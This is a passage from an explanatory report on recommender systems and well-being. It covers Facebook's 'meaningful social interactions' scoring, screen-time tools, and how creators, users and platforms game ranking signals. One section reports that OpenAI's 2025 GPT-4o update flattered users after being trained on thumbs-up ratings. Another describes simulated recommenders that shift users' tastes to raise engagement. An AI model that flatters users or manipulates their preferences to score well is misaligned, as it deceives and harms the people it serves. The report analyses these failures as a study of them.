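This formula assumes that how enriching an alternative is is unrelated to how strongly it attracts the person. That is false in the example, where the other app is less enriching than studying but harder to resist. Suppose both alternatives are equally likely, so their average enrichment is 5, and the service considers a quiz show with enrichment 6 and a choice score of 5.0. It will estimate that recommending the show yields about 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5, which is better than the 5 from recommending nothing. In fact, the person would choose the show over studying but not over the other app, so the show replaces only the more enriching alternative. The person gets 6 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 3.5.

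The method allows for ratings that also reflect temptation, but it works well only if enrichment has clearly different weights in ratings and choices. If its weight is 0.7 in ratings and 0.3 in choices, an error of 0.2 in the gap between the two scores becomes an error of 0.5 in the gap between enrichment and temptation. If the rating is a quick thumbs-up and enrichment's weight in it is only 0.4, the same error becomes 2. If the weights are equal, ratings can't help separate enrichment from temptation.

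### Tests with simulated choices

Anwar and colleagues first tested their rule on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. It produced more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, enrichment or temptation, even when the service had to estimate everything from past data. Ranking by clicks or temptation did better than ranking by ratings or enrichment when the alternatives were on average more tempting and less enriching than the service's own items. Systems that ranked by clicks or temptation mostly recommended trivial items, but they kept users away from those worse alternatives.

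The simulated users behaved as the model assumes, and the researchers set enrichment and temptation to work against each other. The results therefore show that the method can find such a conflict when it exists, but not how common the conflict is among real viewers.

The second test used MovieLens, a dataset of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. It contains no record of what people were offered, so the researchers constructed one from the dates of the ratings. They treated a sample of films as the service's catalogue and a rating of any other film as the choice of an outside option. They also assumed that MovieLens ratings reflect only enrichment, because people visit the site to rate films rather than to watch them.

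If that assumption is wrong, the estimates will be too. With the weights in the example, a service that took the ratings at face value would estimate the documentary's enrichment at 6.2 instead of 8 and the gossip clip's at 3.4 instead of 1. It would wrongly conclude that the clip was better for people than the other app.

The researchers fitted their model to this data, treated the fitted model as the truth, and simulated 50 rounds of viewing. Their rule beat ranking by ratings and ranking by clicks, though the paper shows the margins only in a bar chart. This is weak evidence that the rule would help real viewers because, although the ratings were real, the choices came from the same model the rule was designed for. The outside options were also all films, so the test provides little evidence about alternatives such as sleep or studying.

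### Can a service know what enriches someone?

Anwar and colleagues leave open whether enrichment is what people say they want, what benefits them in the long run, or something else they value. A hard course might benefit someone who never wanted to take it, so a service has to pick a definition before it can collect the right data.

One candidate is what *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) calls considered preferences, the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. This is close to reflective interest, but people mostly never get to make these choices, so a service would have to guess at them.

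Brown (2026) concludes in *Recommended Selves*, as Ekstrand and Willemsen do, that a service will probably have to ask people which desires they endorse. But he accepts that some desires form only when somebody asks about them. In his example, a lawyer discovers that she wants to be a painter when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. If enrichment works like that, a survey would partly create the desires it is meant to measure.

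The objective also needs a value for each option, not just an order of preference. If studying in the example is worth 7 instead of 9 but is just as attractive as before, the service should recommend the documentary only when the chance of studying is above two-thirds. Few people could say whether an evening of revision is worth 7 or 9 on a scale where a drama is worth 5. Small errors matter less when one option is far better than the others, so the method is safer for keeping gambling adverts away from someone who wants to quit than for choosing between a drama and a documentary.

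### Paternalism

A service that shows someone a dull film to get them back to their books has decided how they should spend the evening. Anwar and colleagues reply that their system imposes no values and serves only what the user wants apart from temptation. They add that engagement ranking isn't neutral either, since it serves impulsive wishes. They suggest letting users choose between the two systems at the start, and predict that users would always choose the proposed system because the deliberate side of the person would be making the choice.

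Some evidence supports a weaker version of that prediction. Brown describes a 12-week experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set screen-time limits that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. Many people, though not all, therefore want help with self-control. But limiting one's own screen time is a smaller step than letting a company judge which films are enriching.

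Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that there is no good reason to believe in a true self with better preferences. They say that economists who try to remove mistakes from people's preferences are imagining a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Anwar and colleagues' equations don't require such an agent, but their reply about paternalism comes close to assuming one. *The Econ Within or the Econ Above* defends a more modest view, in which purified preferences depend on how well a person's attitudes fit together, not on an inner agent. If a student plans to study, is glad when they do and regrets the evenings when they don't, their attitudes fit together well, apart from the choice at nine o'clock. The attitudes of a student who is still torn the next morning don't fit together, so a service has no good grounds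 for taking either side.

Practical safeguards can help even if the philosophical dispute continues. *Position* (2026), a paper on optimising language models for users' well-being, proposes letting people choose a well-being mode themselves, giving them short explanations when the system pushes back, and allowing them to override it. It concedes that these safeguards don't remove all paternalism. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) recommends learning what people think about changes in their own preferences. Some people are happy for a service to develop their taste for jazz, so a ban on influencing preferences would go too far.

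Explanations matter especially for a rule like Anwar and colleagues', because it can work by recommending things people won't want. A student who had agreed to this might be grateful for dull recommendations in exam week, but one who hadn't would think the service had nothing good to watch and might cancel.

Accounting for outside options also affects privacy, because the service would need to know whether someone is likely to be studying, asleep or gambling, and much of that is none of its business. The student could tell the service that they have exams until June, which would be more accurate and less intrusive than guessing from their location.

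### Why would a platform send people away?

If the user in the example would probably study instead of watching, the best recommendation brings the service no viewing time and so no advertising revenue. Anwar and colleagues quote Reed Hastings of Netflix, who counted sleep among the company's competitors. They also cite Luis von Ahn, a co-founder of the language-learning app Duolingo, who acknowledged a trade-off between how much the app teaches and how well it keeps its users.

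A company could adopt the objective but count only the enrichment from what people watch on its own service. It would then show the drama to everyone, including the student. It could also undervalue the alternatives, since it writes the surveys used to measure them. If it put the value of studying at 5 instead of 9, the drama would never score lower than the documentary, however likely the person was to study.

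Companies do have some reason for restraint. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, a user with p = 0.9 consumes 14 items for an expected benefit of only 1. If the value of their outside option rises from 1 to 1.1, the benefit falls to −0.4 and they quit. With p = 0.5, the same change reduces the benefit from 9 to 8.4 and they stay. A platform that keeps people only just willing to visit can therefore lose them to a slightly better rival or a new hobby. This gives it a reason to make sessions less moreish, but not to turn away a satisfied user who ought to be studying.

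Competition could strengthen this pressure if people had help comparing services. In the model in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026), a software agent acts for each user. It receives reports from several platforms on how relevant their items are, sees the true value of the item the user consumes, and tracks how far to trust each platform. A platform that kept overselling gossip clips would therefore lose the agent's trust. But this depends on the agent seeing the true value afterwards, which no real service can do. The platforms in the model also earn nothing unless the user picks one of their items, so none of them would gain by suggesting an evening of study. The agent would have to suggest it, and could do so only if its designers had included options outside the platforms.

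## What happened when companies adopted "time well spent" as a goal?

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced a change to Facebook's News Feed that he expected to reduce the time people spent on the service. He said the time they did spend would be more valuable. He called his goal "time well spent", a phrase from a campaign that had begun inside Google. Internal documents leaked in 2021 describe what happened next in unusual detail.

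### The slide deck and the slogan

Tristan Harris worked on Gmail when it had about a billion users. In *Questioning What You Do*, Harris (2017) recalls that the team discussed how to make email engaging but not when it made a real difference to anyone's life. In 2013 he wrote a presentation called *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention* and sent it to about ten colleagues. By the next day, he says, 450 people had it open at once and it had reached Google co-founder Larry Page. An executive then gave Harris a place in his lab, where Harris spent about three years studying ethical design. This is Harris's own account, and he doesn't mention any product that changed because of the presentation.

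RadicalxChange's *Joe Edelman*, a short biography, credits Edelman with coining "Time Well Spent" as the name for a family of metrics and with developing metrics based on meaning for Couchsurfing, a site where travellers find locals to stay with. Such metrics are needed because an engagement metric would count an evening spent scrolling through hosts' profiles as a success, even though the value lies in the stay and the traveller loses time by scrolling.

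Edelman's metrics used surveys. According to his Alignment Forum biography, they led directly to changes in the ranking of Facebook's News Feed and Apple's App Store. The biography includes no evidence for this, and Facebook's formula, at least, ended up counting actions rather than survey answers.

*An ethical attention economy* (Harris, 2015) proposed a certificate and a rating for time well spent, like the label on organic food. Harris left Google in 2016 to work on Time Well Spent, a non-profit he and Edelman had founded, which later became the Center for Humane Technology. A certificate would have let outsiders judge whether a company was meeting the goal, but when Facebook adopted the slogan, it designed the measure itself.

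### Turning "meaningful" into points

Zuckerberg said research had found that passive consumption, particularly of video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He therefore told product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, instead of helping people find relevant content. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, explained that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and rank them higher. His examples included a friend asking for advice and a news article that prompted a lot of discussion.

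This replaced a judgement about whether time was well spent with a type of activity. The two are related. In Lukoff and colleagues' study, people found social media less meaningful when they browsed without interacting, and Cho and colleagues' participants regretted chatting less than browsing. But those chats were mostly with people they knew, and people can also discuss a news article a lot because they are arguing about it.

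Facebook had little more than a month to decide how much each interaction should count, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. It settled on these points for the first half of 2018:

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, agree on the points for likes, reactions, reshares and comments, but report that an ordinary reply to an invitation earned 5 points and a significant one earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were. Interactions between members of the same group were multiplied by 0.5, and those between strangers by 0.3.

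A comment was significant if it contained at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. "Congratulations!" is too short, but "You should be ashamed of yourself" qualifies. For example, someone announces a new job and receives 60 likes, 10 hearts and five long comments from friends. If interactions between friends count in full, the post earns 60 + 50 + 150 = 260 points. A publisher's post about race gets 20 likes, 50 angry faces and 60 long comments from strangers, which earns it 0.3 × (20 + 250 + 1,800) = 621 points. The formula gives the publisher's post more than twice as many points, although Facebook also favoured friends' posts separately, which would have narrowed the gap.

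The weights drew on a Facebook survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who responded than about how they responded. Many put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. The weights still gave a reshare with enough text as much credit as a long comment.

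The company also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write in response. The weights therefore partly reflect what keeps people posting. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the research seemed quite limited, since Facebook's note had no mention of asking people about the content of posts or comments. That is a serious omission in a formula meant to improve readers' time, because someone who writes a post may be delighted with 60 comments that their friends would rather not have read.

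*Metrics by proxy* (Alpert, 2018) defends this kind of formula. Alpert was a Facebook engineer but didn't work on News Feed, and her account is partly guesswork. In her example, research finds that people value comments about twice as much as likes, so the formula counts a comment double. She argues that such a formula partly reflects how people feel because its weights are based on what they said they value. That defence is harder to make for the real weights, which counted a long comment 30 times as much as a like.

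### Did people spend less time on Facebook?

Three weeks after the announcement, Facebook (2018) reported that it had reduced time on the service by about 50 million hours a day. WGBH (2018) put this at roughly 5 per cent, which works out at about two minutes for each daily user. But the fall came in the last three months of 2017, when Facebook had started showing fewer viral videos but, as Computerworld noted, had not yet changed the News Feed.

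Accounts conflict on how the new ranking affected time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as the company had predicted. Metz describes an internal note from November 2019 that found MSI had increased the time people spent looking at their News Feeds in 2018. Both could be true if people spent more time in the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook, for example watching videos, but neither account establishes whether this happened.

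Both agree that more people used Facebook each day as a result. The increase mattered to the company because comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and employees feared users would eventually leave. One employee said in an internal training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. The change was also an attempt to stop the decline in interactions, although Zuckerberg had presented it as a sacrifice.

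Ranking for meaningful social interactions (MSI) worked for a while at Facebook. But by April 2018 the company had found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September the company was mixing more video into the feed in 11 countries. Early in 2019 its ranking team concluded that MSI no longer increased sessions.

### Publishers and parties adapt

Mosseri had warned that pages whose posts drew few comments or reactions could lose the most reach. In the first half of 2018, traffic to BuzzFeed fell by 13 per cent and traffic to the news site Topix by 53 per cent, according to figures that Hagey and Horwitz cite. Publishers therefore had a strong reason to find out what the formula rewarded.

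That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that it rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things nearly all white people have supposedly said. Facebook users commented on it about 16,000 times and shared it 13,000 times, and in many of the comments, people attacked BuzzFeed or argued about race. BuzzFeed's articles about animals and self-care had trouble spreading. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

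Political parties said much the same. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but that these attacks got the most engagement and "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

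Publishers and parties had reasons to blame Facebook for their own choices, and the Polish figure is an estimate. Some of the incentive was also older than MSI. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* reports that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since introducing them about two years before MSI. The same article quotes a former employee warning that many of the leaked documents are casual posts by people who had no part in the decisions.

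Still, people with opposing interests in several countries described the same pressure, and Facebook's own analysis gave them some support. In November 2018, one of its researchers found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. This doesn't show that the comments caused the clicks, since a controversial subject could attract both, but either way a publisher that chose more controversial subjects could expect more readers. Nieman Lab (2021) also describes a report on 2019, which found a rise in articles on abortion, religion and guns and found that angry reactions dominated many pages.

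Facebook's formula counted the effort of writing a long comment as a sign of meaning, whether the person was consoling a friend or insulting a stranger. X makes the same mistake with replies.

### What the holdout could measure

Facebook compared the new ranking with a holdout, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports the results from leaked documents. In 2018 the new ranking increased the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5 per cent. If 20 per cent of users normally give that rating, this would raise the figure to 20.1 per cent, or one more person in every thousand. Differences on other questions, such as whether News Feed showed people who were important to the user, were barely significant or not significant.

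Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare the ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. If half of those people were in the holdout, the survey had a good chance of detecting a difference as small as about 0.02 standard deviations. So the change probably didn't make the average user noticeably happier or unhappier over those months, although it could have helped some people and harmed others.

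However, the comparison excludes anything that affected both groups. When the Polish party made its posts more negative, its followers in the holdout could see them too. If the new ranking made feeds angrier by changing what publishers and parties wrote, feeds in both groups would have got worse, and the difference between them would have stayed near zero.

This could explain why another set of results looks worse. Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. Surveys over time do pick up changes that affect everyone, but they also pick up changes in people's opinion of Facebook unrelated to ranking, so they can't show how much of the decline was due to MSI.

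The change also had benefits. According to one internal memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. Showing more of these posts was the part of the change closest to Zuckerberg's stated aim. A Facebook employee suggested in May 2018 that ranking itself had made friendship on the site a poorer guide to closeness, as Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. On the employee's account, when a feed hides dull posts, people can accept near-strangers as friends without having to see their dull posts, so their friend lists fill up with people they hardly know. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

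### Changing the weights

By 2019, Facebook's data scientists knew that false and violent material was especially common among reshared posts. In April, one of them proposed limiting posts that reached people who were neither friends nor followers of the original author. The team later focused on a scoring term called downstream MSI, which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again.

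Facebook reduced the role of this term for political and health posts in spring 2020, after tests in which false content spread less. But it could do so only for posts its software recognised as political or health-related. An undated internal proposal to remove part of the term for all content explained that the political classifier missed a lot of political content in many of the countries most at risk.

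In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, gave Zuckerberg a plan to extend the change. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing it, but that Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political content.

Facebook took almost as long to lower the weight of the angry reaction. Employees proposed lower weights for emoji reactions in 2019, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. By September 2020 it had cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and it planned to cut it to zero around October. Metz quotes a document in which employees asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier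 to defend in public. Zero was probably the better choice, but how easily a weight can be defended is an odd basis for deciding what an interaction means to users.

Other fixes show how hard it is to assign a fixed value to an action. Facebook planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. Employees also found that people in Myanmar considered the laughing face an insult on a serious post, so the same 5-point reaction could express shared amusement in one country and mockery in another.

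### Time dashboards

Apple and Google responded to the campaign in 2018 by adding tools to their phones that show people how long they use each app. *Google’s Vision doc for digital wellbeing (deck and transcript)* describes Google's dashboard, which arrived with Android 9 that August, as the culmination of five years of thinking since Harris's presentation. Harris had asked designers to create fewer distractions, but a dashboard leaves users to resist them.

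These tools didn't change how any app ranked its content. A person who learned they had spent two hours on YouTube would get the same recommendations the next day. Creators also had no reason to change what they made, so the dashboards didn't lead to the angry posts that followed MSI, but they couldn't improve the feed either.

Total time is also a weak measure of whether time was well spent, since Ahmed and colleagues linked regret more to exceeding an intended time than to the total. A dashboard that shows only the total can't distinguish a two-hour film someone had looked forward to from two hours of short videos they meant to watch for ten minutes. The dashboard would be more useful if people first entered how long they meant to stay.

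Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment with screen-time limits supports binding limits, but it is not evidence that charts of past use work. Massachusetts's lawsuit against Meta also suggests that many people never change such settings. According to internal documents from 2022 that the state quotes, young users rarely changed their settings, and some described trying to change their notifications as "overwhelming".

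### What companies measure now

Companies have mostly moved to narrower questions. By 2020, Meta was regularly asking Facebook and Instagram users in surveys whether they had experienced particular problems, such as bullying, nudity or misinformation, in the past seven days. In 2023, a YouTube survey asked users whether their homepage had shown them too many clickbait videos, too many celebrities or too few new topics. One participant in the industry workshop explained that "a narrow scope works". A platform can reduce the unwanted messages teenagers get from strangers and see the result in a survey, but changes in general well-being are much harder to detect.

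An Instagram experiment had the same pattern. Hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 per cent but had no effect on general well-being. Narrow measures are therefore better for deciding whether a specific change worked. But if none of a company's measures tracks unwanted use, it can improve all of them while people still spend more of their evenings on the service than they would choose to.

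Meta's survey model for Facebook Reels and Pinterest's predictions of later saves, both from 2026, improve on counting clicks. But they are further from Zuckerberg's promise, because neither company asked whether people were glad of the time they had spent. Regulators have started to ask about that time. The European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram concern designs that keep people on the platforms longer than is good for them.

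### Why the goal failed

The idea that people gain more from friends than from endless viral videos was reasonable, and the better results for posts from close connections support it. But the evidence that the change as a whole improved anyone's well-being is very weak, so even a perfect measure of friendly interaction might have had only a small effect.

The metric was a clearer failure. It gave 30 points to an insult and 1 to a quiet sign of approval, and it was based on what people liked to receive on their own posts rather than what they were glad to have read. Those faults could arise without bad intentions. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering at Facebook, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation. That is true, but a formula that rewards long arguments will favour them even if people do little to exploit it.

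Incentives better explain why the faults lasted. Harris (2017) argued in *An Arms Race for Your Attention* that what a company is beholden to reveals its true goals. Facebook earned nearly all its revenue from advertising, yet it launched a change that it expected to reduce time spent, so it was willing to accept some loss. That willingness had a limit. In 2020, Zuckerberg didn't want to give up MSI to reduce false and divisive posts. MSI was supposed to represent users' well-being, but by then Facebook was protecting it for its own sake and for the engagement it brought.

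Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, says in an interview that it is hard to persuade anyone to accept worse numbers now for the chance of better ones in two years (Hendrix, 2024, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*). He also recalls publishers telling Meta that they weren't proud of what its incentives led them to publish.

Facebook could have caught the formula's main fault before launch with a small survey. It ran three tests of the formula, at various strengths, on some of its users before the launch, and it could have asked a few thousand readers whether they were glad to have seen the posts that gained most in those tests. In 2020, two years after the formula went live, it tried ranking political posts partly by answers to a similar question.

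## How are signals of reflective interest gamed?

Publishers learned to provoke arguments because Facebook's 2018 formula rewarded long comments. Creators have the most obvious reason to game a signal, but users, the company and the learning system can also affect it. Users can act strategically, either to steer their own recommendations or to reduce someone else's reach. The company can influence the signal through its choice of questions, buttons and surrounding text. The learning system can raise the signal in ways nobody planned, including by changing what people want.

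A defence against one of these parties may not work against another. For example, a platform can hide its formula from creators, but not from its own staff or from the system it trains.

### When creators ask for saves

An invented example shows how save-baiting dilutes a signal. Suppose users save 6 per cent of the items they endorse and 2 per cent of the items that merely tempt them. If a feed contains equal numbers of both, 6 out of every 8 saves, or 75 per cent, go to endorsed items. Then every creator starts asking for saves, which adds 4 points to both rates. A company that counted saves would see them double, but the share going to endorsed items would fall to 10 out of 16, or 62.5 per cent.

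Endorsed items still have a save rate 4 percentage points higher than the other items, so a system that ranks by predicted saves still puts them first if it can estimate the rates accurately. But the extra saves add random variation, so the platform would have to show each item almost twice as often to tell the two kinds apart as reliably as before.

Asking users to save items does more damage if only some creators do it. If requests come only with the tempting items, and raise their save rate by 4 points, users save both kinds 6 per cent of the time, so saves can't distinguish between them. If the requests add 6 points, the tempting items rank first.

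Creators can also buy fake actions. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence did so on seven platforms to test their defences (*Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026). It paid about 252 euros for more than 100,000 fake engagements, roughly a quarter of a cent each, according to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*. Four weeks later, most of the platforms still had the majority of the fake accounts and engagement.

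### Choosing weights

One might expect a platform to protect its users by giving less weight to signals that creators can easily inflate. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, reach a more surprising conclusion. In their model, two creators compete to appear first in one user's feed, and the user would value one item more than the other on reflection. For each action, such as a click or a like, the platform makes a prediction for each item:

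prediction = value + the user's bias towards taking that action on the item + noise + the creator's effort

The platform ranks items by a weighted sum of these predictions. An action has high value-faithfulness if, before creators interfere, its prediction is on average much higher for the better item. It is noisy if its predictions depend heavily on which data the model happened to learn from, which is more likely when data is scarce. It is strategy-robust if its prediction is hard for creators to inflate.

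The platform wants the better item to come first as often as possible. The paper proves that each action's weight should then be proportional to:

value-faithfulness ÷ variance of the prediction

Suppose the predicted survey answer is 0.4 higher for the better item, with a variance of 0.16, and the predicted click, on the same scale, is 0.1 higher, with a variance of 0.01. The survey answer is four times as faithful, but its weight should be 2.5 (0.4 ÷ 0.16), while the click's should be 10 (0.1 ÷ 0.01). These weights rank the better item first 84 per cent of the time. If the platform ignored noise and set the weights by faithfulness alone, the better item would come first 77 per cent of the time.

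A rare explicit signal therefore should not get a large weight just because it is faithful. But if the platform collected enough survey answers to cut the variance to 0.04, their weight should rise to 10, the same as for clicks. A company that wants surveys to have more influence should spend money on collecting answers and predicting them better before it increases their weight. Milli and colleagues cite Netflix as an example of noise affecting the choice of signal, since it has come to rely more on viewing data, which is far more plentiful than ratings. X's huge weights for rare actions are compatible with this, since they partly offset the rarity.

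In the model, the best weights for the user don't depend on how easily creators can inflate an action. Inflating an action is equally hard for both creators and brings them the same reward, so they put in equal effort and the effects cancel out. The creators are worse off because their effort gains them nothing. They would do better if the platform gave more weight to actions that are hard to inflate.

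This result probably doesn't hold in most real feeds. If a gossip channel can beg for saves with less effort than a university can, their efforts won't cancel out. The model also assumes that each item's value is fixed, whereas BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to make worse articles. The researchers acknowledge that their result would change if creators' effort improved the content, and it must also change if that effort makes the content worse. So platforms also have good reason, for users' sake, to prefer signals that are hard to game.

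The researchers tested the part of the model without strategic creators, using links that people shared on Facebook in 2017. They treated a "love" reaction as a sign of full value and valued each other reaction by how closely it correlated with "love". They compared the model's weights with weights based on faithfulness alone and with Facebook's own weights, which counted each emoji reaction as five likes. Links selected using the model's weights had more value by this measure, less misinformation and better-quality sources.

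The improvement in sources is the more persuasive result because the researchers hadn't built it into their measure of value. But someone can tap "love" as impulsively as they click, so the test doesn't show that people endorsed the links. Publishers also had no chance to respond to the new weights during the test.

### Users who steer their recommendations

People also change their behaviour when they think an algorithm is learning from it. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group rated 11.7 songs on average and the second 6.4, although the player chose songs at random for everyone.

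The researchers had also told half the participants at the start that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These people rated 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds. They also spent less time on each song, as if they were sorting the music rather than enjoying it.

It is less clear that people responded to the information about likes in order to improve their own recommendations. If they had, the information should have affected people who expected recommendations more than people who didn't, but the researchers found no clear difference. Some participants may instead have supplied the data the researchers seemed to want. But Cen and colleagues point out that people told about listening time gave fewer ratings than people told nothing, although the instructions hadn't mentioned ratings. Participants may also have brought habits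 from services like Spotify.

In a survey afterwards, about 47 per cent of participants described clearly strategic behaviour on the platforms they use. This figure is rough because the question gave examples of such behaviour and the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, with quite variable results. One person who wanted to hear more punk gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. Others used private browsing or separate accounts to keep some of their viewing from affecting their recommendations.

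Such behaviour can make a signal better or worse. Someone might enjoy a song but not press "like" because they don't want ten more by the same artist. They are thinking about their future feed, so the missing like may reflect their considered wishes. Another participant pressed "like" on YouTube videos they disliked, and "dislike" on ones they enjoyed, to avoid being pigeonholed. The platform records only the taps, so it can't easily tell these two people apart. Separate buttons for "I enjoyed this" and "show me more" could reduce the need for such tactics.

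A company could also use this effect to inflate its own results. In the experiment, a small change to the instructions produced 80 per cent more ratings, with no improvement in the music. If a company launched a new ranking system while telling users that their likes now mattered more, it could credit the system with likes that the message had produced. Likes could also rise because people are trying to correct a worse feed. For a fair test, the company should keep the buttons and messages the same in both groups and judge the result by a question it didn't use for training.

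### False reports and how to limit them

Users can also turn controls against other people. Meta calls coordinated abuse of its reporting systems to get accounts or posts taken down, typically to silence someone, mass reporting. It removed a network in Vietnam that had falsely reported activists and other government critics (Meta, 2021). Open Development Mekong's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government* says the network's members sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints about their targets, mostly from authentic and duplicate accounts. The Vietnamese government said the removed accounts belonged to "anti-state" elements.

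Smaller-scale gaming seems to be common. Participants in the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* said that people often report or block content strategically to affect what other users see. The paper also cites a 2019 study in which Twitter users reported posts to help their own account or cause. On X, where a predicted report counts heavily against a post, a wave of false reports could also make the model predict more reports on the victim's future posts.

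The simplest defence is to let a complaint change only the feed of the person who made it. But complaints also help to identify bad posts, so platforms don't want to ignore them when ranking other people's feeds. Some cap the number of complaints they count or normalise it, for example by dividing by the number of people who saw the post. If 50 people each complain 20 times about a journalist, counting one complaint per person reduces the total from 1,000 to 50. But this cap doesn't reduce the total if 1,000 people complain once each.

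A trust score can help in that case. The platform could weight each complaint by the share of that person's past complaints that human reviewers upheld. If reviewers had upheld 5 per cent of each person's past complaints, the 1,000 people's complaints would count as 50. Platforms have explored using such scores to decide whether to lower a post's rank immediately or send it to a reviewer first. A patient group could still build trust by reporting real spam, and a new user with an honest complaint would have no record to support it.

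Random sampling makes it hard for creators to solicit survey answers, but it protects less well against fake accounts. At Kuaishou's rates, a video with a million real views gets fewer than 100 survey answers. Fake accounts that answered every survey could produce 100 answers from about 20,000 views. Inverse propensity weighting would reduce their influence if the platform noticed that these accounts always answer. Faking survey answers still takes far more views than faking likes, since 100 fake likes would take only 100 views.

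### When users approve of flattery

A learning system can exploit a signal even when everyone answers sincerely. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, which score each response and make high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour.

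Explicit approval, such as a thumbs-up, can be an impulsive signal, just as a click can. People usually give a thumbs-up before they know how the advice will turn out, and they may give one to warm praise for a weak business plan because it is pleasant to read.

OpenAI missed the problem before launch partly because it judged the update by similar signals. It tested the model on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It finished the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began to withdraw the update on Monday.

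OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, including better use of memory. But it acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and plans to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

### Changing the person

Long-term satisfaction is harder to raise with flattery, but a system can raise it by changing what satisfies people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with simulated users. Each user's taste is a point on a circle, and users value items more the closer the items are to that point. Their tastes drift towards what they expect the feed to offer. Users with some tastes choose more predictably, which makes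 them easier to serve.

The researchers compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. They then scored the items users chose against the users' current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
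|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best when judged by users' current tastes because it had shifted those tastes to ones that were easy to satisfy. Judged by users' initial tastes, its recommendations were worth almost nothing. If a platform had surveyed these users at the end, they could have honestly said they were satisfied. Fraud filters and trust scores wouldn't have helped because there would have been no false answers to detect.

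The penalty works by also rewarding the system for items that suit the other two sets of tastes. It reduced the score on current tastes by about 30 per cent but prevented the most extreme changes. A company can't observe these tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The penalty worked almost as well when that model stood in for real users during training.

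These results don't show that real recommenders manipulate people in this way. The researchers designed the simulation so that changing users' tastes would benefit the recommender, and they say nobody has yet measured how often this happens in practice. Their penalty would also discourage changes of taste that users have asked for. A service could exempt those changes, but it would have to record users' wishes before its recommendations had much time to influence those wishes.

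### Comparing the signals

The costs in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has measured what it takes to game most of these signals.

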